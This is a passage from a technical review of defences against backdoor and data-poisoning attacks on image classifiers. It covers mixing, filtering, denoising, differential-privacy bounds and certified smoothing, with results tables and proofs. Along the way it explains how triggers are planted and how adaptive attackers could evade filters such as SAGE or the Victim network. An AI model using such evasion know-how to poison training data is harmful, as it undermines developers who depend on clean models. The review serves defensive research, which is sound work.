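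One version of PureGen combines the two approaches. The energy-based model picks out the most unusual images, and the defender purifies only those. Against the stronger Narcissus pattern, this gave 5.74% attack success with 90.52% clean accuracy, compared with 5.21% and 86.16% for diffusion on every image. However, Bhat and colleagues found these settings through an extensive search, which a defender could not easily repeat without a known attack to test against.

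SAGE would have difficulty defending against the reflection attack because it depends on the unverified poisoned images resembling the verified ones. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could evade SAGE by making the poisoned images more diverse, though they did not test this. The reflection attack already varies its trigger from image to image, so two verified examples might reveal little about the others.

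## Mixing combined with filtering or with trusted images

A defender who expects a filter such as SAGE to miss some poisoned images can mix the images the filter keeps, so that the missed ones do less harm. A defender who has some images known to be clean can also mix these with the suspect ones, or mix only the clean ones. Mixing is only one part of each of these methods, so their headline results don't show how much it contributes.

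### Letting one network learn the trigger

In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu and colleagues train two networks on the same poisoned data. They let one, the Victim, learn the backdoor, and they use that network to choose safer images for the other, the Beneficiary. The developer keeps only the Beneficiary.

A trigger usually looks much the same in every poisoned image, so a network often learns it within a few passes over the data, before it can recognise birds or trucks. At that stage its predictions are confident for poisoned images and uncertain for most others. Zhu and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the entropy of each prediction. They use Grosse and colleagues' formula for noisy copies, but here $p_k$ is the probability that the Victim gives to class $k$. With ten classes, a prediction that gives one class a probability of 99% has an entropy of about 0.08, compared with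 2.30 for one that gives every class the same probability.

The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one pass, then only on suspicious images, those whose prediction entropy is below a threshold. This strengthens its response to the trigger and slows its learning of everything else. On CIFAR-10, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three passes, on a scale where the least certain prediction scores 1.

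The Beneficiary then trains for 100 passes on the remaining images, using a form of mixing called AttentionMix. For another 100 passes, it also trains on the suspicious images without their original labels. It predicts a new label for each one, and the defender subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from that label. For example, if the Beneficiary still has a trace of the backdoor, it may label a stickered stop sign "speed limit". If the Victim gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.9, the subtraction leaves only 0.1 of that label.

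### How AttentionMix blends two images

AttentionMix blends part of one image with the same part of another. It uses the network's final feature maps $F_i$, small grids that record where in the image each learned feature appears. The sum of their squares is an attention map:

$$A' = \sum_i |F_i|^2.$$

The defender enlarges this map to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which gives $A$. The region to blend is wherever the first image's map reaches a threshold $t_m$, set to 0.1:

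$$M = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{where } A^1 \ge t_m \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

The next step is to calculate what share of each image's attention falls inside that region:

$$w_1 = \frac{\mathrm{sum}(M \odot A^1)}{\mathrm{sum}(A^1)}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{\mathrm{sum}(M \odot A^2)}{\mathrm{sum}(A^2)}.$$

These shares set the blending weights $\lambda_a = w_1/(w_1+w_2)$ and $\lambda_b = w_2/(w_1+w_2)$. The mixed image and its label are

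$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x_1 + M \odot (\lambda_a x_1 + \lambda_b x_2),$$

$$\tilde{y} = (1-w_1)\,y_1 + w_1(\lambda_a y_1 + \lambda_b y_2).$$

In one example from the paper, a cat's region contains 87% of the cat image's attention and, by these formulas, about 71% of the dog image's. Inside the region, the blend is 55% cat and 45% dog, and the label is 61% "cat" and 39% "dog".

Zhu and colleagues argue that a backdoored network attends to the trigger, so blending the attended region damages the trigger. The formula for the mixing weight $\lambda_a$ makes this less effective against a patch in a corner. Suppose the region around a yellow square contains 90% of the network's attention on the sign image but only 5% of its attention on the other image. Then $\lambda_a$ is 0.95, so the square keeps 95% of its strength and the label is still 95% "speed limit". In practice the low threshold makes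 the region fairly large, so the other image will usually get more weight than in this example.

AttentionMix also has much of mixup's basic weakness. When the blended region of a poisoned image contains the trigger, the trigger keeps a strength of $1-\lambda_b$, and the target label's share is at least as large, at $1-w_1\lambda_b$. A poisoned image used as the second image can lose its trigger and still contribute some of its label, as with CutMix. But AttentionMix does not generally separate the trigger from the label, so it depends on the filter to make poisoned images rare.

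### What mixing adds to filtering

Zhu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on CIFAR-10. For the attacks with false labels, they poisoned 10% of the whole training set. The clean-label rate is also 10%, but probably of the target class. Ten percent of the whole training set would be the entire class, and poisoning all of it would normally have lowered clean accuracy much more.

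The patch was 2 by 2 pixels, and the blended trigger was a cartoon mixed in at 10%. The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence (%) | Filtering only (%) | Filtering and AttentionMix (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 100.00 | 10.01 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Clean-label patch | 96.93 | 2.70 | 2.09 | 1.01 |
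| Blended cartoon | 99.76 | 76.70 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| WaNet (warping) | 95.84 | 90.97 | 25.16 | 0.54 |
| Dynamic | 95.18 | 93.04 | 50.01 | 1.13 |

Filtering provided most of the defence against patches, while mixing provided most of it against the cartoon. With WaNet and Dynamic triggers, the filter missed enough poisoned images for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. Mixing helped but did not stop these attacks. The low final success rates depended on relabelling the suspicious images and subtracting the Victim's predictions. Mixing also lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, most of which the later steps recovered.

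The appendix reports worse results for the Beneficiary after its first 100 passes, before relabelling begins. WaNet still succeeded 75.33% of the time and Dynamic 76.34%. Clean accuracy was also lower in most cases, so the networks in the table may have trained for longer. Either way, the results for warping and changing triggers do not show that AttentionMix is a sufficient defence on its own, even after filtering.

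Zhu and colleagues also replaced AttentionMix with other mixing methods and left the rest of their method unchanged. One, Attentive CutMix, pastes only the regions that an attention mechanism selects and sets the label according to their area.

| Mixing used in the full method | *BadNets* patch (%) | Clean-label patch (%) | Blended cartoon (%) | WaNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.27 | 20.03 | 3.49 | 42.10 |
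| CutMix | 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 53.23 |
| Attentive CutMix | 0.40 | 2.97 | 4.62 | 13.88 |
| AttentionMix | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Any form of mixing is enough against the *BadNets* patch once the filter has removed most of the poisoned images. Mixup gave the lowest attack success rate against this patch, although it did badly against patches when Borgnia and colleagues used it alone. Mixup was much weaker than CutMix against the clean-label patch, as expected for a method that ties the patch's strength to its label. Its attack success rate there was 20.03%, far above the 2.70% from filtering without mixing.

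All four methods kept attack success below 5% against the cartoon, which covers the whole image. AttentionMix had a large advantage only on WaNet and Dynamic, and those figures may be unreliable. For both mixup and CutMix, the paper gives exactly the same clean accuracy and attack success rate for WaNet as for Dynamic. This is probably a copying error, which would mean that at least one of the two sets of results is wrong.

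The stripe attack, SIG, is missing from both comparisons. The full method reduced SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 64.79% to 0.17%, and the rate had already fallen to 3.40% before relabelling. These figures do not separate the effect of mixing from that of filtering.

The exact region that AttentionMix blends may not matter much. When Zhu and colleagues raised the attention threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the region became much smaller but attack success barely changed. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell because a few scattered pixels from the second image contributed a label without showing a recognisable object.

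### Mixing unlabelled images with trusted ones

In semi-supervised learning, the network trains on its own predicted labels when it is confident in them. An attacker can add a trigger to unlabelled pictures of birds. The network correctly predicts "bird" for many of them, and then learns to associate the trigger with that class.

Wang and colleagues designed their defence, Backdoor Invalidator, for this situation. They assume that the attacker can alter only the unlabelled images, because a developer can check the few labelled ones carefully. In their main tests, the attacker poisoned 0.2% of the whole training set.

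The most effective triggers in these tests covered the whole image. One of them, Mosaic, repeats small marks in a grid, so many of the marks remain when the image is cropped or partly covered.

Backdoor Invalidator first applies a Gaussian blur to the training images, which weakens fine patterns such as the grid. It also changes what the network learns from unlabelled images early in training. Instead of learning which class an image belongs to, the network learns which classes it does not belong to. The program draws class $j$ as an excluded class with probability

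$$(1-g_j(x))\,\sigma_t,$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the network's predicted probability for class $j$, and $\sigma_t$ is the share of images that get the same prediction after weak and strong alterations. Early on, $\sigma_t$ is small and the network learns from few exclusions. Wang and colleagues argue that a trigger is easy to connect with one class but hard to use as evidence against all the others.

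Mixing with trusted images starts in the second stage of training, when the network has already learned a good deal about birds and horses without relying on the trigger. The trusted image always gets the larger weight, $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, and the network's prediction for the unlabelled image supplies that image's share of the mixed label.

Wang and colleagues report that the complete defence reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. This average evidently covers only the strongest attacks, since three of the five never succeeded more than 35.8% of the time without a defence. For example, the defence reduced the success rate of the small-patch attack from 13.4% to 1.4% on CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, a common semi-supervised method.

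Their tests of the separate parts show what the mixing contributes. The table gives results for Mosaic with FixMatch.

| Parts of the defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: attack success (%) | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 93.8 | 71.1 | 91.8 |
| Blur | 92.6 | 8.9 | 59.4 | 11.2 |
| Excluded classes | 86.4 | 1.2 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
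| Mixing | 93.9 | 26.7 | 70.4 | 53.8 |
| Blur and mixing | 93.1 | 5.7 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| Blur and excluded classes | 84.1 | 0.4 | 51.3 | 0.3 |
| All three | 93.4 | 2.5 | 65.4 | 3.2 |

Mixing with trusted images was the weakest of the three measures against the attack, but it hardly affected clean accuracy. Blur and excluded classes reduced attack success to less than 1% on both datasets. Adding mixing raised attack success to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% on CIFAR-100, but recovered 9.3 and 14.1 percentage points of clean accuracy, respectively.

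Wang and colleagues added mixing for this purpose, but the second stage also brings back ordinary training on confident guesses, so mixing may not account for all of the recovery.

With mixing alone, the attack succeeded twice as often on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suggest that with more classes, the trigger appears much more often with the target label than with any other single label. A rough calculation supports this. If $\lambda$ is uniformly random, the unlabelled image has an average weight of 0.25. With ten classes, the target class then receives 0.325 of the label when the trigger is present, about four times as much as any other class. With 100 classes, it receives 0.2575, about 34 times as much as any other class.

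Another possible cause is the share of the target class that was poisoned. Poisoning 0.2% of the whole set means poisoning 2% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but 20% in CIFAR-100. The experiment changed both this share and the number of classes, so it cannot separate their effects.

### Repairing a model with blends of clean images

Neural mask Fine-Tuning, from *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, starts with a trained model that contains a backdoor. Karim and colleagues use mixup on a small set of clean images, usually 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10).

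As in the other repairs with mixup, none of the blends contain the trigger, so training on them does not maintain the backdoor. Karim and colleagues reason that the ideal repair would train the network on triggered images with their true labels, and that blends can replace these images when the defender does not know the trigger.

With so few images, changing all the network's parameters could damage its normal abilities. Karim and colleagues therefore keep the original parameters $\theta$ and learn one number per neuron, called a mask, that scales the neuron's incoming weights. They choose the masks $M$ to minimise

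$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}(\theta \odot M) + \eta\,\lVert 1 - M\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\text{mix}}$ is the mixup loss on the clean images. The second term discourages large changes and matters most when there are very few images. Each mask can range from 1 down to a minimum that gets smaller in deeper layers. The repair can almost silence a neuron deep in the network but changes the early layers less.

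Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced attack success by an average of 95.56 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.81 points. The table shows the results when Karim and colleagues replaced mixup with other ways of altering the clean images. Each attack succeeded 100% of the time before repair.

| Alteration of the clean images | *BadNets* patch (%) | Stripes (SIG) (%) | Blended noise (%) |
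|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| CutMix | 7.42 | 6.31 | 99.58 |
| Cutout | 5.33 | 5.34 | 100.00 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the parameters, with no masks, left blended noise with a success rate of only 4.81%, so mixup may be less essential against that attack than it first seems. *Neural Attention Distillation* found the opposite result for mixup, which failed almost completely against blended noise even with five times as many clean images. How the defender updates the network evidently matters at least as much as the kind of mixing.

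Karim and colleagues measured mixup's contribution more directly by repairing networks with 10 or 100 clean images, with and without mixup, for three attacks, including WaNet. Without mixup, attack success was only about 8% to 12%, so most of the reduction came from the clean images and the masks. Adding mixup lowered attack success by roughly another six percentage points, usually with a small loss of clean accuracy.

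Stopping the attack did not always restore the right answer. Poison accuracy after repair was 86.82% for the patch and 85.61% for blended noise, but only 55.18% for stripes, even though the stripe attack's success rate was almost zero.

The method was weakest against a composite attack, which uses a combination of features from ordinary images as its trigger and still succeeded 21.60% of the time. Reflections also consist of ordinary image content, so the method may be less effective against them too.

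### Where the clean images come from

These methods suggest that mixing works better when at least one image in a blend is clean. A clean image cannot add another copy of the trigger, and if it has enough weight, it keeps any trigger in the other image faint.

However, none of the three studies compared trusted with untrusted images under the same mixing method. Zhu and colleagues did not test AttentionMix without the filter, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their weighting rule with ordinary mixup.

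*The Victim and The Beneficiary* needs no trusted images, so it suits a developer who has only a third-party dataset. However, the images it treats as clean are only probably clean, and even that depends on the Victim learning the trigger faster than it learns ordinary objects. Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates of 10% to 50% and explain that the Victim learns the trigger better at higher rates.

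They did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could poison fewer images, which the backdoor detection study *PSBD* (2024) calls the most common adaptive scenario. The reflection attack already poisons fewer images. It also varies its trigger between images, as Dynamic does, and filtering alone hardly reduced Dynamic's success.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested an adaptive attack on a related defence, which steers poisoned and clean images into different branches of a network. The attacker used a training objective that made the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of clean images. The attack succeeded 80.84% of the time without the defence and 1.90% with it. The paper's explanation is that the disguise depends on the attacker's objective, which the defender does not use. This is encouraging for methods that separate poisoned images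 during training, but an attack on the Victim would need to slow its learning of the trigger as well as disguise the poisoned images' features.

Backdoor Invalidator depends on the labelled images being clean. If an attacker could poison them, the weighting rule would help the attack by giving those images at least half the weight in every blend. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned labelled data is a limitation.

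The number of trusted images affected accuracy more than protection. With only four labelled images per class on CIFAR-10, the Mosaic attack succeeded 3.2% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 78.1%. Mosaic's success rate rose to 21.3% on CIFAR-100 when the attacker poisoned all the unlabelled images of the target class.

Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack either. An obvious one would replace the fine grid with a smooth pattern or a blurred reflection, which Gaussian blur would leave largely intact.

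Neural mask Fine-Tuning also needs clean images, but very few. With one image per class on CIFAR-10, it reduced the Dynamic attack's success rate from 100% to 6.91%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.52% to 83.10%. A developer could inspect these ten images by hand, but might miss a faint trigger.

Karim and colleagues considered an attacker who knows that the repair mostly changes the deeper layers. This attacker trains a clean network, freezes its last five convolutional layers, and continues training on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to form in the earlier layers. With 30% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded only 49% to 59% of the time, and clean accuracy was 66% to 73%. Poisoning 75% of the data raised attack success to at least 93%, but clean accuracy fell to about 25%, which any developer would notice.

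This test shows that such a backdoor is hard to plant, but Karim and colleagues do not report whether their method can remove it. The attacker also has to control the training, so someone who can only alter a dataset could not plant this backdoor.

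## What can be proved about noise, mixing and denoising

A proof about a defence covers every attack within a stated limit, including adaptive ones, while experiments cover only the attacks that researchers tried. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee relevant to mixing and denoising. Differential privacy limits how much any one training image can affect the model. Randomised smoothing trains many models on noisy copies of the data and guarantees that small changes to the images cannot change the models' majority vote.

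### Why a private model is hard to poison

Differential privacy was originally a way to protect people whose records are in a dataset. Someone who sees the finished model should hardly be able to tell whether the dataset included any particular person. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are training sets that differ in one image, and $M(D)$ is the model that a partly random training procedure produces from $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

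$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one image can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 1.105. If training with one stickered stop sign in the data usually produced a backdoor, training without it would have to produce one almost as often.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on poisoning. Let $C \ge 0$ measure how far a model is from what the attacker wants, and let $J(D)$ be its average over the randomness in training. If the attacker alters $l$ images and $\delta = 0$, then

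$$J(D') \ge e^{-l\varepsilon} J(D).$$

The proof alters the images one at a time. Each alteration changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so it changes the average cost by at most the same factor.

For a backdoor, the cost can be the share of triggered test images that the model does not assign to the target class. If a model trained on clean data assigns 1% of them to that class, the cost is 0.99. An attacker who wants a 90% success rate has to reduce the cost to 0.10, which takes at least $\ln(9.9)/\varepsilon$ altered images. That is 3 images at $\varepsilon = 1$, 23 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 230 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Ruling out such an attack with 500 poisoned images (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set) would require $\varepsilon$ below 0.0046.

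If $\delta$ is not zero and the cost never exceeds $B$, the limit is weaker:

$$J(D') \ge \max\left\{e^{-l\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{B\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\; 0\right\}.$$

Ma and colleagues also attacked small private regression models and found that the attacks grew stronger as they altered more items, but remained much weaker than the bound allows. They could not tell whether the bound was too loose or their attacks were too weak.

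Neural networks show a similar gap. The usual private training method, DP-SGD, limits the size of the gradients and adds random noise to them. When Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) used it on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Witches' Brew, the attack without a trigger, succeeded only 4% of the time, though clean accuracy was 76%. At those settings the bound reaches zero by the fourth altered image, and the attacker had altered 500, so the bound does not explain the protection. Borgnia and colleagues found that the same attack still succeeded 86.25% of the time with a gradient noise level of 0.01.

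### The DP-InstaHide theorem

Borgnia and colleagues looked for privacy in the training images instead of the gradients. An earlier method, InstaHide, averaged images and multiplied the result by a random mask, but other researchers soon broke it. DP-InstaHide replaces the mask with random noise:

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + \dots + x_k) + \eta.$$

Each value in $\eta$ comes from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|\eta|/\sigma}$. The theorem assumes that the absolute differences between any two images add up to at most 1. If the defender draws $T$ blends from $n$ images, the privacy cost is

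$$\varepsilon = T \log\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right) \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}, \qquad \delta = 0.$$

(The paper takes the larger of two expressions, but this one is always at least as large as the other.)

The proof compares blends from the full dataset with blends from the same dataset without one image, $x_0$. A random group of $k$ images leaves out $x_0$ with probability $1 - k/n$, and removing $x_0$ then makes no difference. If the group includes $x_0$, the proof swaps it for another image. Since $x_0$ has a weight of $1/k$, the swap moves the average by at most $1/k$. Moving the centre of the Laplace noise by that distance changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. Combining the two cases gives the expression inside the logarithm, and the bounds for the $T$ blends add up.

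The $k$ in $T/(k\sigma)$ therefore comes from the smaller weight of each image. Borgnia and colleagues give a bound of $1/\sigma$ for noise alone and conclude that mixing makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger. But each image also appears in $k$ times as many blends. The exact formula includes this effect and never falls below $T/(n\sigma)$. When there are as many blends as original images ($T = n$), this minimum is $1/\sigma$, so the guarantee is no stronger than with noise alone.

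For example, at $\sigma = 1$ and $T = n = 50{,}000$, the exact formula gives 1.72 without mixing and 1.14 with four-way mixing, compared with 1 for adding noise once to each original image. Each blend reveals less about an image, but the theorem does not show that a whole training set of blends reveals less.

### The guarantee in numbers

The following figures are calculations from the theorem, not results that Borgnia and colleagues report. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one differ by 3,072 in total, so the theorem requires dividing every value by 3,072. Laplace noise with a scale of 16/255, one of the stronger settings in the experiments, becomes

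$$\sigma = \frac{16/255}{3{,}072} \approx 2.04 \times 10^{-5}.$$

With four-way mixing and 50,000 blends,

$$\frac{T}{k\sigma} = \frac{50{,}000}{4 \times 2.04 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{8}.$$

The exact formula gives nearly the same value. Under the bound of Ma and colleagues, an attacker who alters a single image could reduce the cost by a factor of $e^{610{,}000{,}000}$, so the bound gives no practical guarantee. Even $\varepsilon = 1$ would require noise with a scale about 3,400 times the full brightness range.

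The theorem's guarantee is also too weak under other readings. Borgnia and colleagues plot $\varepsilon$ for the same values, $n = T = 50{,}000$. If the plot uses 16/255 directly as $\sigma$, without dividing by 3,072, the exact formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 211 for four-way mixing. That value would be too low, and $e^{211}$ is still far too large to be useful. The calculation also counts each blend once, whereas their networks trained for 40 passes, and drawing new blends in every pass would multiply $\varepsilon$ by 40.

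Real attackers change less than a whole image. A 4 by 4 colour patch covers 48 values, so it changes an image by at most 48 in total instead of 3,072. Repeating the argument for an attacker who can only add such a patch gives a figure of about 10 million, which is equally useless.

### Labels and the match with experiments

The theorem covers only the images. Mixup blends the labels too, and DP-InstaHide adds no noise to them. The proof swaps $x_0$ for any other image, but if the two images have different labels, the swap also changes the blended label.

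The proof is easy to adapt to clean-label attacks. Replacing an original image with its poisoned version does not change the label, so the noise only has to hide the change in pixels. A dirty-label attack also changes the label, and the theorem does not bound the effect of that change.

The evidence for DP-InstaHide is therefore experimental. Borgnia and colleagues varied $k$ and the noise and measured the success of an adaptive version of Witches' Brew. They write that the theory predicts the results "surprisingly well". Theory and experiment agree in trend, since the calculated $\varepsilon$ and the measured attack success both fall as $k$ or the noise increases. Any explanation in which more mixing and noise disrupt the attack would predict the same trend.

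They did not run this comparison on patches, where two-way mixup without noise had failed completely once the whole target class was patched. They suggest that differential privacy does better in practice than in theory because it guards against a worst case that rarely occurs. A patch that is identical in every poisoned image may be closer to that worst case than small, carefully calculated changes.

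### A vote among models trained on noisy images

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the training images. The defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model, and repeats this many times. The models then vote on each test image.

Suppose 90% of the models answer "stop". If the attacker has changed the training images by a total distance $d$, undoing the change would shift the noisy training sets by $d$. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the share answering "stop" would then be at least

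$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This stays above one half as long as $d < 1.28\sigma$, so the vote would have been the same without the attacker's changes. In general, if the leading class has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_B$, the condition is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

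where $\delta_i$ is the change to training image $i$ and $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2$ is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to its values. If $r$ images carry the same trigger, the largest trigger that the proof covers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$.

The proof guarantees only that a triggered stop sign gets the answer it would have received if no training image had carried a trigger. That answer may still be wrong, because the trigger can cause a model trained without triggers to misclassify the sign. The comparison model is also trained on any false labels in the data, so the proof does not cover the damage they do.

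On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.2$ and 1,000 models, each fine-tuned on 0.1% of the training data. Their triggers were one pixel, four pixels or a faint noise pattern, all with a norm of just 0.1. Clean accuracy fell from about 60% to 57%. Among triggered test images that fooled an ordinary model, RAB classified about 43% correctly. For about 24% of the same test images, the correct answer also came with a guarantee.

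### Denoising the training set with a certificate

The noise that makes RAB's proof possible also makes the training images harder to learn from. Hong and colleagues add the noise to the whole training set, then remove it with a diffusion model before training. They leave test images unchanged. The proof still holds, because it holds whatever the defender does with the noisy images, including denoising them. The certificate therefore depends only on the noise and the vote, and is not evidence that the diffusion model removes triggers.

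The certified distance is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and Hong and colleagues measure the attacker's changes by summing their norms over all training images. To calculate certificates, they trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10, which took 1.7 days on one A100 graphics processor. The models' clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the weakest noise to 58% with the strongest.

They then tested the denoising without the large vote against seven attacks, usually with 1% of the training set poisoned. The table shows results for changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel and an attacker who knew the network's architecture. Each cell gives attack success and clean accuracy.

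| Attack | No denoising (%) | $\sigma = 0.1$ (%) | $\sigma = 0.25$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 68.8 / 93.6 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 92.7 |
| Convex Polytope | 12.2 / 93.7 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 92.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 92.7 |
| Witches' Brew | 65.0 / 92.3 | 9.0 / 86.5 | 3.0 / 71.9 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1.0 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 92.6 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 7.0 / 93.4 | 0.0 / 93.3 | 0.0 / 92.6 |
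| Sleeper Agent backdoor | 35.0 / 92.4 | 17.0 / 86.1 | 8.0 / 73.0 |

Denoising reduced accuracy only slightly when the defender fine-tuned an already trained network, but much more when the defender trained one from scratch, as in the tests against Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet helped. With that starting point and $\sigma = 0.25$, Witches' Brew never succeeded, and clean accuracy was 79.0%.

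The results are only weak evidence about ordinary backdoors, because the clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks had hardly worked in the first place and Sleeper Agent puts no visible trigger in the training images. When Hong and colleagues limited Sleeper Agent's changes by their Euclidean norm instead, weak denoising at $\sigma = 0.1$ raised the attack's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%, while stronger denoising at $\sigma = 0.25$ lowered it to 19.5%.

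The tested attacks were also far outside the certified distance. Hong and colleagues calculate that a change of 16 levels in every pixel of one image has a norm of 3.48, and over 500 poisoned images the norms can add up to 1,740. If 10,000 models all agreed, a certificate with 99.9% confidence would cover a distance of only about 0.8 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 3.2 at $\sigma = 1$. Hong and colleagues acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between certificate and practice, since the attacks failed even where nothing could be certified. They also claim the guarantee only for attacks that leave the test image unchanged, so it does not cover backdoors.

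### Real triggers compared with certified distances

A 4 by 4 colour patch can change 48 values by up to 1 each, so the change has a norm of at most $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$. For a white patch on a mid-grey background, the norm is about 3.5.

For reflections on German traffic signs, Liu and colleagues report a mean squared error of 73.44 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the norm on the 0 to 1 scale is

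$$\frac{\sqrt{73.44}}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 13.$$

They also report a signal-to-noise ratio of 24.98 decibels for the same images, which implies a norm of about 22. Averaging over images cannot explain the difference, because it would change the ratio in the opposite direction. Both values are far above the certified distances.

The next table combines the changes to all poisoned images as in RAB's formula, by taking the square root of the sum of their squared norms. This favours the defences more than adding the norms would, because it gives a smaller total.

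| Trigger | Norm per image | Poisoned images | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels in every value, 32 by 32 image | 1.74 | 500 | 39 |
| 4 by 4 colour patch | Up to 6.9 | 500 | Up to 155 |
| Reflection, 224 by 224 image | About 13 | 151 | About 160 |

With 1,000 models in full agreement and $\sigma = 0.2$, RAB can certify a combined distance of about 0.5, which is enough to cover its own test trigger on at most 24 images. Certifying the strongest patch on 500 images would require a $\sigma$ of nearly 50, even with 10,000 models in full agreement. Noise at that level would be nearly 50 times an image's full brightness range and would destroy its content.

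This comparison depends on image size, because the same average change per pixel gives a larger norm on a larger image. On a 32 by 32 image, a reflection as strong as those on the German signs would have a norm of about 1.9, or 3.1 by the other measure. The strongest certificate could barely cover one such image, but not an attack that needs dozens of them.

These certificates therefore give no guarantee against practical patch or reflection attacks. The defences may still work against such attacks, and diffusion purification has removed many patches in experiments. Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how hard a trigger is to remove, because a bold patch moves an image far from the original but may be easy to paint over.

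### Counting poisoned images instead

Some certificates hold for a limited number of poisoned images, whatever the size of the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses two training methods that allow such certificates, DP-SGD and Deep Partition Aggregation. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into $N$ separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a vote. An attacker who alters $R$ images can change at most $R$ votes, so the prediction cannot change if the winning class leads by more than $2R$ votes.

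The 2026 method also adds Gaussian noise to the test image and calculates one guarantee for both stages. This fills a gap in RAB's definition, because it compares the triggered image under poisoned training with the clean image under clean training. For partition aggregation, the new proof combines the two stages in a simple formula,

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon),$$

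where $\delta_b$ is the privacy cost of the test-time noise alone and $\delta_c$ is the combined cost. The trigger in the test image still has to be small, however. One experiment on handwritten digits allowed a change with a norm of 0.2, far less than a visible patch. The DP-SGD version also requires training many models, and both versions can lower accuracy.

The limit on the number of images is also strict. With 100 parts, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, even a unanimous vote protects against at most 49 altered images, about a tenth of the 500 used in many patch attacks.

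The reflection attack on Chinese traffic signs used only about 18 poisoned images, so a lead of more than 36 votes out of 100 would rule out any effect of the poisoning. But that training set is so small that each of the 100 classifiers would learn from about 20 images, fewer than one for each of the 22 classes.
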